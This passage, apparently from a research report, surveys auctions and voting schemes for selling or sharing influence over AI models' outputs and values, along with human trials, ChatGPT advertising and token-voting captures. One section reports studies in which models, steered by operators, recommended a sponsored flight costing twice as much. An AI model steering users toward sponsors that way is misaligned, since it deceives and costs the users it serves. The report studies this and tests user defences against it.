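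Suppose an advertisement for a trip to Hawaii can begin with "Fly" or "Stay". An airline's model picks "Fly" 80% of the time, and a resort's model picks it 30% of the time. If the airline bids $3 and the resort bids $1, the chance of "Fly" is

(3 × 80% + 1 × 30%) / 4 = 67.5%

The airline pays only if its bid changes the word, and it then pays the lowest bid that would have changed it. To find that amount, the auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Fly" if the number is below the chance of "Fly". It can then check which word it would have picked with the same number at lower bids.

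| Random number | Word if the airline bids nothing | Word if it bids $3 | Airline pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Fly | Fly | $0 |
| 0.50 | Stay | Fly | $0.67 |
| 0.60 | Stay | Fly | $1.50 |
| 0.90 | Stay | Stay | $0 |

On average the airline pays about 32 cents for this word. If the odds were similar throughout a 30-word advertisement, it would pay nearly $10.

Dütting and colleagues assume only that an advertiser prefers one set of probabilities to another if every token's probability is closer to what the advertiser's own model would give, without overshooting. Their auction doesn't require advertisers to state what a text is worth to them, and a higher bid always moves the probabilities toward those of the advertiser's model.

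This rules out some natural alternatives, such as a geometric average. Suppose two advertisers both want the first of three words to appear half the time, but disagree about the other two. One wants them to appear 40% and 10% of the time, and the other wants the reverse. With equal bids, a geometric average gives the first word a 56% chance, which is more than either wants.

The auction's weakness is that the auctioneer has to know the advertisers' true models. In this example, the airline could easily misrepresent its model by submitting one that picks "Fly" 97% of the time, which would raise the overall chance of "Fly" from 67.5% to the 80% it wants. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an advertiser could usefully misrepresent its model one token at a time. Such changes would be harder to plan over a whole text, but an advertiser could instead instruct its model to mention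 the brand more insistently.

Soumalias and colleagues add that an advertiser can pay for words that turn out to be useless. It might win every token of "For the cheapest flights to Hawaii, book via" and then lose the auction for its own name. A later "not" could also reverse the meaning of a sentence the advertiser has already paid for.

Dütting and colleagues demonstrated the text blending on a custom version of Google's Bard. An invented airline and resort shared an advertisement at intermediate bids, but two competing hotels never did. When bids were nearly equal, the model sometimes garbled the names and advertised a "Gamma Resort" and a "Beta Hotel" that didn't exist. It also made up discounts, including 20% off all flights. The demonstration didn't test the payments or include any bidders.

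### Choosing among complete replies

Soumalias and colleagues' own mechanism, MOSAIC, sells influence over the whole reply. When a user asks a question, a language model writes several drafts, and each advertiser scores every draft. MOSAIC then picks one at random, with better odds for drafts that advertisers score highly and for those the ordinary model would likely write. A setting called τ determines how much the ordinary model's probabilities count.

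As in training, the goal is to maximise the advertisers' total reward minus a penalty for drift. Suppose the ordinary model favours two drafts equally, and only one mentions a music school. The school values the mention at 2, and τ is 1. The mechanism picks the draft with the mention 88% of the time. The school gets an average value of 1.76 and pays 0.33, so it keeps 1.43. If it claimed to value the mention at 4, the chance would rise to 98% and the payment to 0.60, leaving the school only 1.36.

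Honesty is an advertiser's best strategy even if there are only two drafts and both are poor. The formula gives the best odds for any set of drafts without a training run that might fall short of them, which answers the objection that Soumalias and colleagues raise against VCG. As the number of drafts grows, the odds approach those of a model trained on the advertisers' combined rewards.

The drafts can still cause problems. An ordinary model almost never mentions a particular brand, so the mechanism gives the drafting model short descriptions of the advertisers, which the advertisers supply. The honesty result covers the scores but not these descriptions. Soumalias and colleagues say the descriptions should be factual and easy to verify, but also compare them to search engine optimisation, where businesses routinely adjust their wording to get more attention.

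Researchers tested MOSAIC on Llama-2 7B with 50 invented questions, each with two invented advertisers, and ran every question 25 times. When the drafting model knew about the advertisers, four drafts produced replies closer to the theoretical optimum than 20 drafts did without that information. With 20 informed drafts, the replies nearly matched the optimum, which the researchers had to estimate because training an optimal model for each question would have taken too much computation. Advertisers did better on average by taking part, and the platform earned revenue. When the drafting model knew nothing about the advertisers, writing more drafts didn't help them and may have hurt them slightly.

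With two advertisers, twenty drafts of 100 tokens require 2,060 passes through a language model, compared with 100 for an ordinary reply and 200 for the token auction. According to Soumalias and colleagues, standard techniques for speeding up text generation reduce the computation to about that of five ordinary queries. A platform can also write all the drafts at once, so the user waits about as long as for a normal reply. This takes much less computation than a separate training run for each party.

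### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Later designs mostly try to reduce the computation needed to include advertisements in replies, or to make the advertisements less intrusive. *LLM-Auction (2025)* trains a model to write replies directly from the user's question and profile, the candidate advertisements and the bids, balancing advertisers' value against the user's experience. In experiments, it allocated advertising more efficiently than earlier mechanisms. But the auction's desired properties hold only approximately, because the outcome depends on what the model has learned rather than on an exact formula.

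*Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising (2026)* uses a separate auction for each segment of the reply, which can be a token, a sentence or a paragraph. Advertisers compete with unsponsored material, so a segment doesn't have to contain an advertisement. Bidding honestly is each advertiser's best strategy within a segment. If the segments are whole paragraphs, an advertiser is less likely to pay for half a message, but it could still pay for a paragraph that the next one undermines.

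In *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026), an advertiser that bids more gets more candidate replies, which gives the platform a better chance of finding an effective one. A bid of 10, for example, gets 10 candidates. An automated evaluator rates each candidate from 1 to 5 on how likely a user is to engage with the advertisement in it. If the ratings are right, the payment rule makes honest bidding optimal on average. But the ratings aren't calibrated to actual click rates, so the worked example can't predict what a platform would earn.

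### Simulated parties, and money on the same scale as reward

In the payment tests on Llama-2 7B, reward models stood in for Sun and colleagues' groups, and copies of one language model with different instructions stood in for Soumalias and colleagues' advertisers. No person or company stated a preference or paid a charge. The researchers calculated what each party would gain under various reports. This can confirm that a formula works as intended, but it can't show whether a hospital manager would understand it or trust the provider to apply it. Sun and colleagues also varied only one group's report at a time, so they did not test for collusion.

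The calculations also subtract payments directly from rewards, as if one point of reward were worth one unit of money. Soumalias and colleagues compare how likely an advertiser's own model and the ordinary model are to write a given reply, and define the advertiser's reward as the logarithm of that ratio. If the advertiser's model is 20 times as likely to write the reply, the reward is about 3. Under this definition, a corner shop and an airline with similar instructions would value their mentions about equally. The platform's "revenue" is in the same units.

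A provider that charged real money would have to choose an exchange rate, and the wrong rate would bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose it charges the helpfulness group in the earlier table $100 per point, but a point is worth $200 to that group. If the group is honest, it gets $210 of value and pays $62, which leaves $148. If it doubles its claimed size, it gets $708 and pays $537, which leaves $171. A rich group would inflate its report, consistent with the argument about the value of a dollar. The tests couldn't detect this because they used the same exchange rate for every group.

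People who don't take part, such as the user who asked the question in MOSAIC, count only through the penalty for drift. Raising τ from 1 to 4 in the music school example would cut the chance of the advertisement from 88% to 62%, but also the school's payment from 0.33 to 0.12. The platform sets τ, so it gives up revenue when it protects the user. In Sun and colleagues' scheme, the penalty preserves whatever the starting model did, whether or not that was good for patients and other outsiders.

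### Equal representation without payment

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tests a way to share influence without using money. It uses sortition, the random selection used to form citizens' assemblies. The researchers start with 1,394 people who rated chatbot answers for PRISM, a public dataset that also records the raters' backgrounds. A lottery then selects 145 of them to match the US adult population on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education.

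In the "hard panel" version, the developer trains only on the comparisons of those 145 people and gives each person equal weight. In the "soft panel" version, it keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each person by their chance of selection. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft version's training objective equals the average of the hard version's objective over all the panels the lottery might draw.

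They trained Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the evaluation, they used 75 principles that a separate, broadly representative group of about 1,000 Americans had drawn up. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on these principles and ranked the models' answers. At 8 billion parameters, the hard panel's answers beat those of a model trained on all the raters 61.8% of the time, and the soft panel's did 52.0% of the time. Both panels' advantages grew with model size.

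The 52.0% figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of representation. The hard panel was a single draw, and since the two objectives are equal on average, its larger advantage may be partly due to luck or to repeated training on a smaller dataset. Even the soft panel didn't isolate the effect of demographics, because it also removed the extra weight of people who had rated more answers. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, and the judge was another language model.

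This approach needs only one training run, and a person's wealth doesn't affect how much their ratings count. Exaggerating a rating doesn't increase a person's influence, because the training uses only which of two answers they rated higher. For the same reason, the approach can't give more weight to someone with more at stake. A panel member could still steer the model by giving the higher rating to the answer they like less, and Sana and colleagues didn't test for that.

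## What experiments with people show

The payment tests on language models had no human participants. In other trials, people have used free tokens or credits to vote on a model's behaviour or on public policy. These trials show how people spend a limited budget of influence and what they think of the rules, but they can't show whether people would report honestly under a VCG rule.

### Voting on an image model's stereotypes

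In *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) asked 177 people how an image model should handle gender stereotypes. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens on a blockchain. The first round had 102 participants from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The second had 75 blind people in the United States.

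Participants considered an image that OpenAI's DALL·E had produced for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They discussed it with a chatbot and with one another, then divided their tokens among four proposals for the model:

- leave it as it is
- use additional information about the user
- track and apply the user's preferences
- add specific flags or tags to requests

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the vote. Some people used quadratic voting, in which four tokens gave an option two votes. The others used what the paper calls ranked voting, in which people split their tokens as they liked and each token counted as one vote. Under each method, either everyone had equal voting power or 20% of the participants held 80% of the tokens.

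In the unequal version, a fifth of the participants each had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others. If everyone put all their tokens on one option, this fifth would cast 80% of the votes under ranked voting but only 50% under quadratic voting. Taking the square root of tokens reduces their advantage because the researchers fixed how much each person could spend.

The average participant divided their tokens as follows:

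| Group | Leave as is | Use more user information | Track preferences | Add flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South, quadratic, equal | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Global South, quadratic, 20/80 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Global South, ranked, equal | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Global South, ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |
| Blind US users, quadratic, equal | 12% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
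| Blind US users, quadratic, 20/80 | 11% | 21% | 32% | 34% |
| Blind US users, ranked, equal | 5% | 18% | 36% | 41% |
| Blind US users, ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 38% | 22% |

Some rows add up to well under 100%, presumably because people left tokens unspent.

In the first round, the voting method was associated with how people split their tokens. Pillai's trace, which measures how far groups differ on several outcomes at once, was 0.11, and a difference at least that large would turn up about 2% of the time if the method had no effect (P ≈ 0.02). Most of the difference came from the second option, which got about 15% of tokens under quadratic voting and 27% under ranked voting. Tracking preferences still had the highest average share in all four groups. In the second round, which had blind participants, the P value for the method was 0.37, so there is no clear evidence of an effect among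 them.

Unequal power had no significant effect on the split in either round (P = 0.63 and 0.40). A further analysis, which let the effect of power depend on the voting method, gave a P value of 0.08 in the second round. Sharma and colleagues call this significant, although it misses the usual 5% threshold. The result seems to reflect the gap between 41% and 22% for flags or tags among the ranked voters, and each of those groups had only 18 people. The same kind of analysis raised the first-round P value for the voting method to 0.11.

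None of these tests measures how unequal power affects the result of a vote. The averages weight each participant equally, however many tokens they held. If five people held 80% of the tokens in a group of 25, they could decide a ranked vote even if they split their tokens much as everyone else did.

The choice of options also limits what we can learn from the trial about a shared model. Two of the four options would adapt the images to each user, so someone who expects to see a female nurse and someone who wants more variety could both get their way. Participants often asked for this kind of control, such as being able to choose from several images. A harder test would be a choice where one side can gain only if the other loses, such as how cautious a single assistant should be with everyone.

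### What participants thought of the rules

Participants preferred equal power. When power was equal, they were less inclined to expect the distribution of power to produce unexpected outcomes, by almost a full point on a five-point scale, and they scored the process 0.28 points higher for electoral democracy. They also rated quadratic voting 0.39 points fairer than ranked voting (P = 0.037). Quadratic voting did more to make people feel that the method gave them a meaningful voice when power was equal, with an effect 0.62 points larger than when power was unequal.

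Other ratings were less favourable to quadratic voting, which scored about 0.2 points lower on both participatory democracy and civil liberties. These scales come from Varieties of Democracy, a project that measures countries' political systems, and it isn't obvious what "judicial constraints on the executive" means in a one-hour exercise about an image model. The survey also had more than 20 ratings, so for each feature of the vote that the researchers tested, about one rating would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. The finding on unexpected outcomes is strong enough to hold up despite this, but the finding on fairness may not be.

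OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a summary by the company that funded the project, reports that people see a voting method as fairer if it shows how strongly they feel and gives everyone an equal say. The ratings support the claim about an equal say but don't test the one about strength of feeling, because both voting methods let people put more tokens on the options they cared about most.

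Sharma and colleagues write that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one person, one vote would have, but no group in the trial used one person, one vote. The researchers recruited only people from underserved groups, so the trial had no dominant majority for them to outvote.

The number of participants differs between accounts of the project. The University of Illinois' project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235. An earlier report, *Inclusive.AI* by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, gives 183, with 102 in the first round and 81 in the second. The 2026 paper also gives 102 for the first round but only 75 for the second, a total of 177. None of these documents explains the differences. The researchers also ran a pilot with 56 people, but adding them to either total doesn't give 235.

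### Voting on how a model describes a political debate

A companion study, *Aligning AI with Public Values* by Sharma, Potter and colleagues, used the same platform and four voting rules for a more partisan subject. The 114 participants, all US residents, saw GPT-4's interpretation of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate and discussed it. They then voted on whether to keep the model as it was, have it provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

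All four groups gave the largest average share to more specific facts (33% to 43%) and the second largest to analysing emotions (24% to 31%). The paper's abstract says that the voting method significantly influenced outcomes, but the paper gives no statistical test of whether the method affected how people allocated tokens. The paper also suggests that the people with most of the tokens narrowed the gap between emotions and feedback, but the published averages can't show this because they count everyone equally.

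Equal power again did better in the ratings, raising participants' sense of political equality by 0.81 points out of five. Quadratic voting and equal power each made people less worried about unexpected outcomes, and combining them had an additional effect. However, of the four combinations, quadratic voting with unequal power had the highest average satisfaction with the process (4.17), and quadratic voting with equal power had the lowest (3.89). These differences are small for groups of about 30.

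One participant correctly explained that unequal token holdings mattered less under the quadratic rule because only the square root of a person's tokens would count. Republicans and independents were more likely to raise concerns about the rule's complexity or about what developers would do after the vote. Some participants in both studies doubted that companies would act on the results, and neither paper reports that a vote changed a model.

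### Do people spend tokens as theory predicts?

People in the debate study seem to have spread their tokens across options under both the ranked and the quadratic rule. In theory, people who want to win should do this only under the quadratic rule and put every token on one option under the ranked rule. In the ranked group with equal power, people put an average of 39% of their tokens on specific facts. If everyone had backed a single option, 39% of people would have put all their tokens there and 61% none. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically differ from the average, would then have been 49 percentage points, but it was 23. In the quadratic groups, it was 34 points with equal power and 23 with unequal power, so there is no sign that the quadratic rule made people spread their tokens more.

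This is probably because participants were describing their preferences rather than trying to win. They received the same payment whatever the result, so they had little reason to work out a strategy. The flat rule therefore looks more informative in these trials than it might be in a contest with real consequences, where people could learn to put everything on one option.

Kaplow and Kominers (2017) anticipated this kind of problem. They argue that social and psychological forces would largely determine how people behave under quadratic voting, and that the results would have few of the features economists derive for perfectly rational voters.

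Laboratory work on storable votes, which let people save votes for decisions that matter more to them, is more encouraging. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey found that people didn't follow the hard-to-calculate strategies that theory recommends. But they did cast more votes when they cared more, and the group's total benefit came very close to the theoretical prediction. A voting rule may therefore work well even if people get only the general idea right, as long as their mistakes aren't all in the same direction.

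### A test on California propositions

Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested storable votes and quadratic voting on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for California's November 2016 ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure bonds. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

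Participants said how they would vote on each proposition and divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of the two systems. To give the vote some consequences, they promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

The researchers replaced the quadratic formula with a choice among four kinds of ballot:

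| Ballot | Number of votes | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Green | 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Yellow | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Red | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each vote had to go to a different proposition. The weights are close to what a person with four credits could buy at quadratic prices: one vote on each of four propositions, about 1.15 on each of three, about 1.41 on each of two, or two on one.

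Suppose a voter gives the propositions 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and each vote is equally likely to matter. Multiplying the points by each ballot's weights and adding the results gives 100 for the blue ballot, 108 for green, 105 for yellow and 80 for red, so green is best. With votes still equally likely to matter, the red ballot is best only for someone who cares more than three times as much about their top proposition as about the next one.

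In the experiment, 40% of people chose the red ballot, but it was the best choice in theory for only 24%, given the points they had reported. Participants understood that they should vote on what mattered most to them, and they usually cast their chosen ballot's votes on their highest priorities, but many gave up too much influence over everything else. Storable votes required a simpler decision, since each person had four ordinary votes and one bonus vote to add to any proposition. Of these participants, 74% put the bonus vote on the proposition they had rated most important.

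All four propositions had the same result under the new systems as under majority rule. The immigration proposition was the closest, losing by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting.

A single set of four results is weak evidence of how a system would perform in general, so Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 electorates for each system by repeatedly drawing people at random from their samples. They scored the outcomes on a scale from 0%, equivalent to a coin toss, to 100%, where the side with more points always wins. With the ballots people had actually cast, quadratic voting closed 64% of the gap between majority rule and a perfect score, and storable votes closed 29%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because majority rule happened to do much better in the quadratic sample, leaving less room for improvement.

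The researchers also combined the samples and simulated three patterns of voting, ranging from theoretically ideal to partly random. On average, quadratic voting scored 97%, storable votes 94% and majority rule 89%. These gains are modest, and no difference between the averages was statistically significant.

Minority victories sometimes reduced total welfare. With the actual quadratic ballots, welfare fell in 36% of the simulations where a minority won at least one proposition, compared with only 3% in the combined sample when everyone voted as theory recommends. Quadratic voting worked better in these data when everyone also had an ordinary vote on each proposition, because those votes partly offset the effect of so many people choosing the red ballot. A provider that gave users voice credits could also give them an ordinary vote on each proposition.

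All these welfare figures assume that everyone had the same total at stake, because each person had exactly 100 points to divide. They can show whether a system directs people's influence to the questions that matter most to them, but not whether equal credits give too little influence to someone with far more at stake than everyone else.

### Quadratic voting as a survey method

Many people can at least complete a quadratic ballot. In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) surveyed a panel of registered US voters on ten policy proposals, including gun checks, abortion and the minimum wage. One group of 1,095 used a seven-point scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". A second group of 1,048 watched a 90-second introduction and then had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the proposals at quadratic prices. A third group of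 1,055 did both.

Completion rates were similar, at 68% for the ordinary survey and 65% for the quadratic one. People spent longer on the quadratic survey, about 132 seconds against 102, and revised their answers about five times instead of once. Quarfoot and colleagues take this as evidence that scarce credits make people think about trade-offs. That is plausible, but people may have made some of the revisions because they ran out of credits.

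Opinions also looked less extreme in the quadratic votes, which were closer to a bell curve, while many answers on the ordinary scale clustered at the ends. The budget accounts for at least part of this change. Someone who feels very strongly about all ten proposals can give every one an extreme rating on the ordinary scale. With 100 credits, that person can cast only about three votes on each, out of a possible ten, so their answers look moderate even though their opinions haven't changed.

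This makes quadratic ballots more useful to a developer for ranking a person's priorities than for measuring how divided the public is. Quarfoot and colleagues do, however, find some initial evidence that the ballots give a clearer picture of the most strongly motivated respondents. An average of ordinary ratings is most likely to hide these people's views.

According to OpenAI, another team in its grant programme found in every session a small group who felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions. Majority voting produced results that this group strongly disagreed with. It would be useful to know whether credits would have changed those results, and whether the majority would have accepted the change.

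### Why free tokens say little about paying

No one in these studies spent their own money to influence a model's behaviour. Quarfoot and colleagues chose virtual credits partly because asking people to commit their own resources would introduce the effects of income. That was sensible for a survey, but it leaves out those effects, which critics of payments find most objectionable.

The 20/80 condition is the closest substitute for unequal wealth. Participants' dislike of it suggests that people object when a few voters start with far more influence than the rest. But participants who received extra tokens from a researcher gave up nothing to use them, and the number of tokens they received didn't reflect how much they cared. People might be more tolerant of someone who paid for extra influence and compensated the others, or less tolerant if that person was simply rich. The published ratings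 don't separate the favoured fifth from everyone else, so they don't show whether the people who gained from the inequality also disliked it.

High ratings for fairness wouldn't make a rule legitimate, either. Participants in the image study rated the experience 6.23 out of seven for being enjoyable or meaningful, but they had volunteered, received a $40 gift card, and had little to lose from the result. The researchers recruited some through their own contacts. People who trusted AI more also tended to think better of the voting rules. OpenAI adds that some of its grant teams found online recruits unusually optimistic about AI, and that many found opinions changed from day to day. In a more demanding test, researchers would ask people who had lost an important decision whether they accepted it, and ask again some weeks later. They would also include people affected by the model who had no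 vote.

Using money would probably also change how much people spend. In the image study, participants used between 84% and all of their tokens on average, depending on the group, since tokens had no other use. Suppose instead that participants could buy votes at quadratic prices from their $40 and keep the rest. Someone who valued their preferred option at $5, and whose votes each had a 5% chance of changing the result, would do best to buy an eighth of a vote for less than two cents. Real people might buy nothing, or they might spend several dollars on principle, in which case the votes would measure their generosity and means as well as their stake in the outcome.

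An experiment could test this with a version of quadratic voting that returns all the payments to the voters, as described in *One Man, One Bid* (Goeree and Zhang, 2016). Researchers would also need participants with very different incomes and a change to a model that those participants use. They would have to measure separately how much each person stood to gain or lose, because the bids alone wouldn't reveal it.

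## What systems already in use show

Nobody in the experiments with people spent their own money on influence, but companies and investors routinely do when they buy advertising in AI assistants, custom versions of models, voting tokens or company shares. None of these systems sets a shared model's values by charging each party for its effect on the others, but each is similar in some way.

### Advertising beside an answer

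OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Logged-in adults see them on the free version and on Go, a low-cost subscription. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives the number of countries covered as 89, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports annualised ad revenue of $1 billion at the end of August, or at most about a dollar a year per weekly user.

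An ad in ChatGPT is a box below the answer, with a headline, a short text, a picture and a link. Advertisers set the most they will pay per click or per thousand views, and OpenAI's guide *Ads in ChatGPT* suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click. A second-price auction that takes relevance into account then picks the ad. In a simple version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a bookshop bids $4 with a score of 0.5 and a travel agency bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the agency wins by 2.4 to 2. It pays $2.50 a click, the lowest bid that would have matched the bookshop's result.

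This is close to the VCG payment for a single item, and many businesses evidently cope with it. But they are buying a space that only one of them can fill. The losing bookshop goes without, whereas a hospital that loses a dispute over how cautious a shared model should be still has to work with the result.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official positions of six assistants as of May 2026:

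| Assistant | Official position on paid content |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer, which don't influence it |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
| Meta AI | No disclosed paid placement in chats, but Meta may use conversations to personalise ads on its platforms |
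| Perplexity | Product listings, in which advertisers can't pay to appear |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on responses |

Even an ad within a Google overview is a separate sponsored unit. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented assistant that auctions space inside the generated text, so the auctions that Dütting, Soumalias and their colleagues designed were still proposals in May.

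OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in January 2026 that the company "will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*. The company also keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system writes the reply while another reads the conversation and looks for a suitable ad. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser's bid to influence the answer.

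It is unclear how ad revenue might affect training. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model that its developer had trained or adjusted to bring in advertising money. This could happen without any request from an advertiser, since a developer might notice that a chattier model led to more clicks and keep it for that reason. The centre raises this concern about incentives as a question, without evidence that OpenAI has done it.

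Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether payment had influenced a model's answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes computers that can issue a certificate proving which program produced an output. A provider could use such a certificate to show that the program that wrote an answer took no bids as input, but it wouldn't show why the developer had trained the program to behave as it does.

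### Paying to change the answer

Models often favour a sponsor if the company running the assistant tells them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits a test in which Wu and colleagues gently steered 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Most of the models recommended the sponsored flight.

*Just Ask for a Table* also tested defences for users. The best one, a short request added to the user's question, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. That is encouraging for shoppers, who can compare prices once they see them side by side. It would help less with a model that had quietly become more or less cautious, because users would have no prices to compare. Both studies tested models under instructions that the researchers wrote, so they aren't evidence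 that any provider gives such instructions.

Qiu and Mei cite research in which users often missed ads inserted in a chatbot's replies, and in some cases found those replies at least as helpful as ones without ads. Software can detect inserted product mentions fairly reliably, but it is less reliable when an answer only stresses a product's strengths or leaves out a competitor.

Qiu and Mei measure that kind of influence by comparing the chance that the assistant recommends a product with and without the payment. If a hotel comes up 30% of the time when it pays and would otherwise come up 20% of the time, the payment adds ten percentage points. Usually only the provider can run both versions. A VCG payment depends on a similar comparison, between the model as it is and the model without one party's report, so the parties would have to trust the provider's figures there too.

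Businesses can also pay to shape what an assistant reads. *TIME* has created articles for AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for models, and brands can pay to include information in them. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, reports that Perplexity apparently blocked this material and that the "sponsored" label may vanish when an assistant turns the article into a recommendation.

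*GEOHunter* (2026) investigates a network of accounts that publish paid promotional articles. One of its tools finds the accounts, and another sends assistants the questions that the articles answer, then traces the pages the assistants cite back to the network. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines a newer method, which places ads in the tool servers that AI agents call during a task. In both cases the money goes to a publisher or a tool's operator, so an assistant's answer can change even if its provider keeps every promise about its own ads.

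Advertising is therefore good evidence that companies will pay for access to an assistant's users and can handle second-price auctions, but weak evidence about selling influence over values. The main providers have either declined to sell influence over their assistants' answers or don't disclose selling it, presumably because they expect users to object. OpenAI found that ads had no effect on consumer trust, but those ads were labelled boxes below the answer, and OpenAI sells them.

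### Paying for a private version

A customer can avoid most disputes over a shared model by paying to customise its own version. The cheapest way is to write standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. A customer can also connect the model to its own documents or pay for further training.

Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, are a simple example. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent that a business has paid for. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) reports that the business sets up the agent with its own instructions, product lists and live data. Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (2026) explains that this conversation is separate from the one in which the ad appeared. A furniture shop can therefore have its agent promote sofas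 without changing what ChatGPT tells anyone else.

An ordinary price is enough when customers can buy private versions of a model, because no mechanism has to weigh one customer's wishes against another's. For example, the millionaire would pay up to $9,950 for a cautious assistant, while 50 people with $10,000 each want a frank one. If a private version costs $2,000, the millionaire can buy it and the others can keep the frank model. Everyone gets the assistant they want, and no one has a reason to exaggerate how much they value it.

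Problems return when the customer isn't the person affected. In the airline test, the operator's instructions amount to a customised model, and the traveller pays double for the flight. A hospital might pay for an assistant that discourages patients from asking for expensive tests. This creates no dispute with other hospitals, but it may create one with the patients, who didn't choose the model. A label helps patients only if they see it and can go elsewhere.

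Customers who can change only a model's instructions still share its knowledge, most of its habits and its provider's restrictions. If one hospital wants those restrictions looser and another wants them tighter, buying separate instructions doesn't resolve the disagreement. Separate instructions also don't help when the parties need the same behaviour from the model.

Wealth still matters, though less than it would in an auction for the shared model. ChatGPT users who dislike ads can upgrade to a plan without them, or stay on the free plan and accept fewer messages a day. People who can't afford the upgrade get worse service, but buying it doesn't let anyone decide how other people's assistants behave.

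### Buying votes with tokens

Blockchain organisations come closer to selling control of something shared. Many give each token one vote, and anybody can buy tokens. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) says that token-weighted voting matches influence to a holder's economic stake, but that wealthier holders may dominate.

Holdings are often extremely unequal. In 2022 the analytics firm Chainalysis examined ten large organisations of this kind and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Some of the biggest accounts may belong to exchanges that hold tokens for thousands of customers, so there could be more owners than it appears, but an exchange can vote with those tokens itself.

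That happened in 2020 on Steem, a social media blockchain whose token holders elect its operators. The entrepreneur Justin Sun had bought the company behind Steem, along with its large holding of tokens. When the operators froze that holding, three exchanges used their customers' deposits to help Sun vote in replacements. Many users responded by copying the blockchain without the company's tokens and moving to the copy, which they named Hive.

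In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion to obtain more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project. The attacker used those votes to approve a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker, then repaid the loans. The borrowing, the vote and the repayment all happened in a single transaction. The project lost about $180 million.

A case from July 2024 is harder to judge, because nobody broke any rules. A group of investors in Compound, a lending service, proposed that the organisation put 499,000 of its tokens, then worth about $24 million, into a product the group ran. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636. Only about 13% of the 10 million tokens in existence were voted, so less than 7% were enough to win. After an outcry, the group agreed to cancel the plan in return for work on a scheme to pay token holders.

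These captures were cheap partly because voters don't spend their tokens. Someone can buy tokens, vote and sell them again, and the influence costs only the fees and any fall in the price. A VCG rule instead charges people for the loss their reports impose on others. If the Compound proposal would have cost the other holders $24 million, the group would have paid about that much to get its way. The failures of token voting are therefore an argument against letting people buy votes they can resell, but not directly against charging people for the effect of their reports.

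Systems already in use show two risks for any scheme that lets outsiders buy influence. Most people don't vote on most decisions, so a determined buyer needs far less than half of the total influence to win. And if a system checks who holds influence only at the moment of the vote, people can vote with influence they have borrowed. Ballandies and colleagues describe conviction voting, in which support for a proposal gains weight the longer it stays in place. This would stop someone who borrows tokens for a single transaction, but not a patient investor. They also describe counting the square root of each holder's tokens, but Bennett and colleagues showed that holders can get around this by splitting their tokens across wallets.

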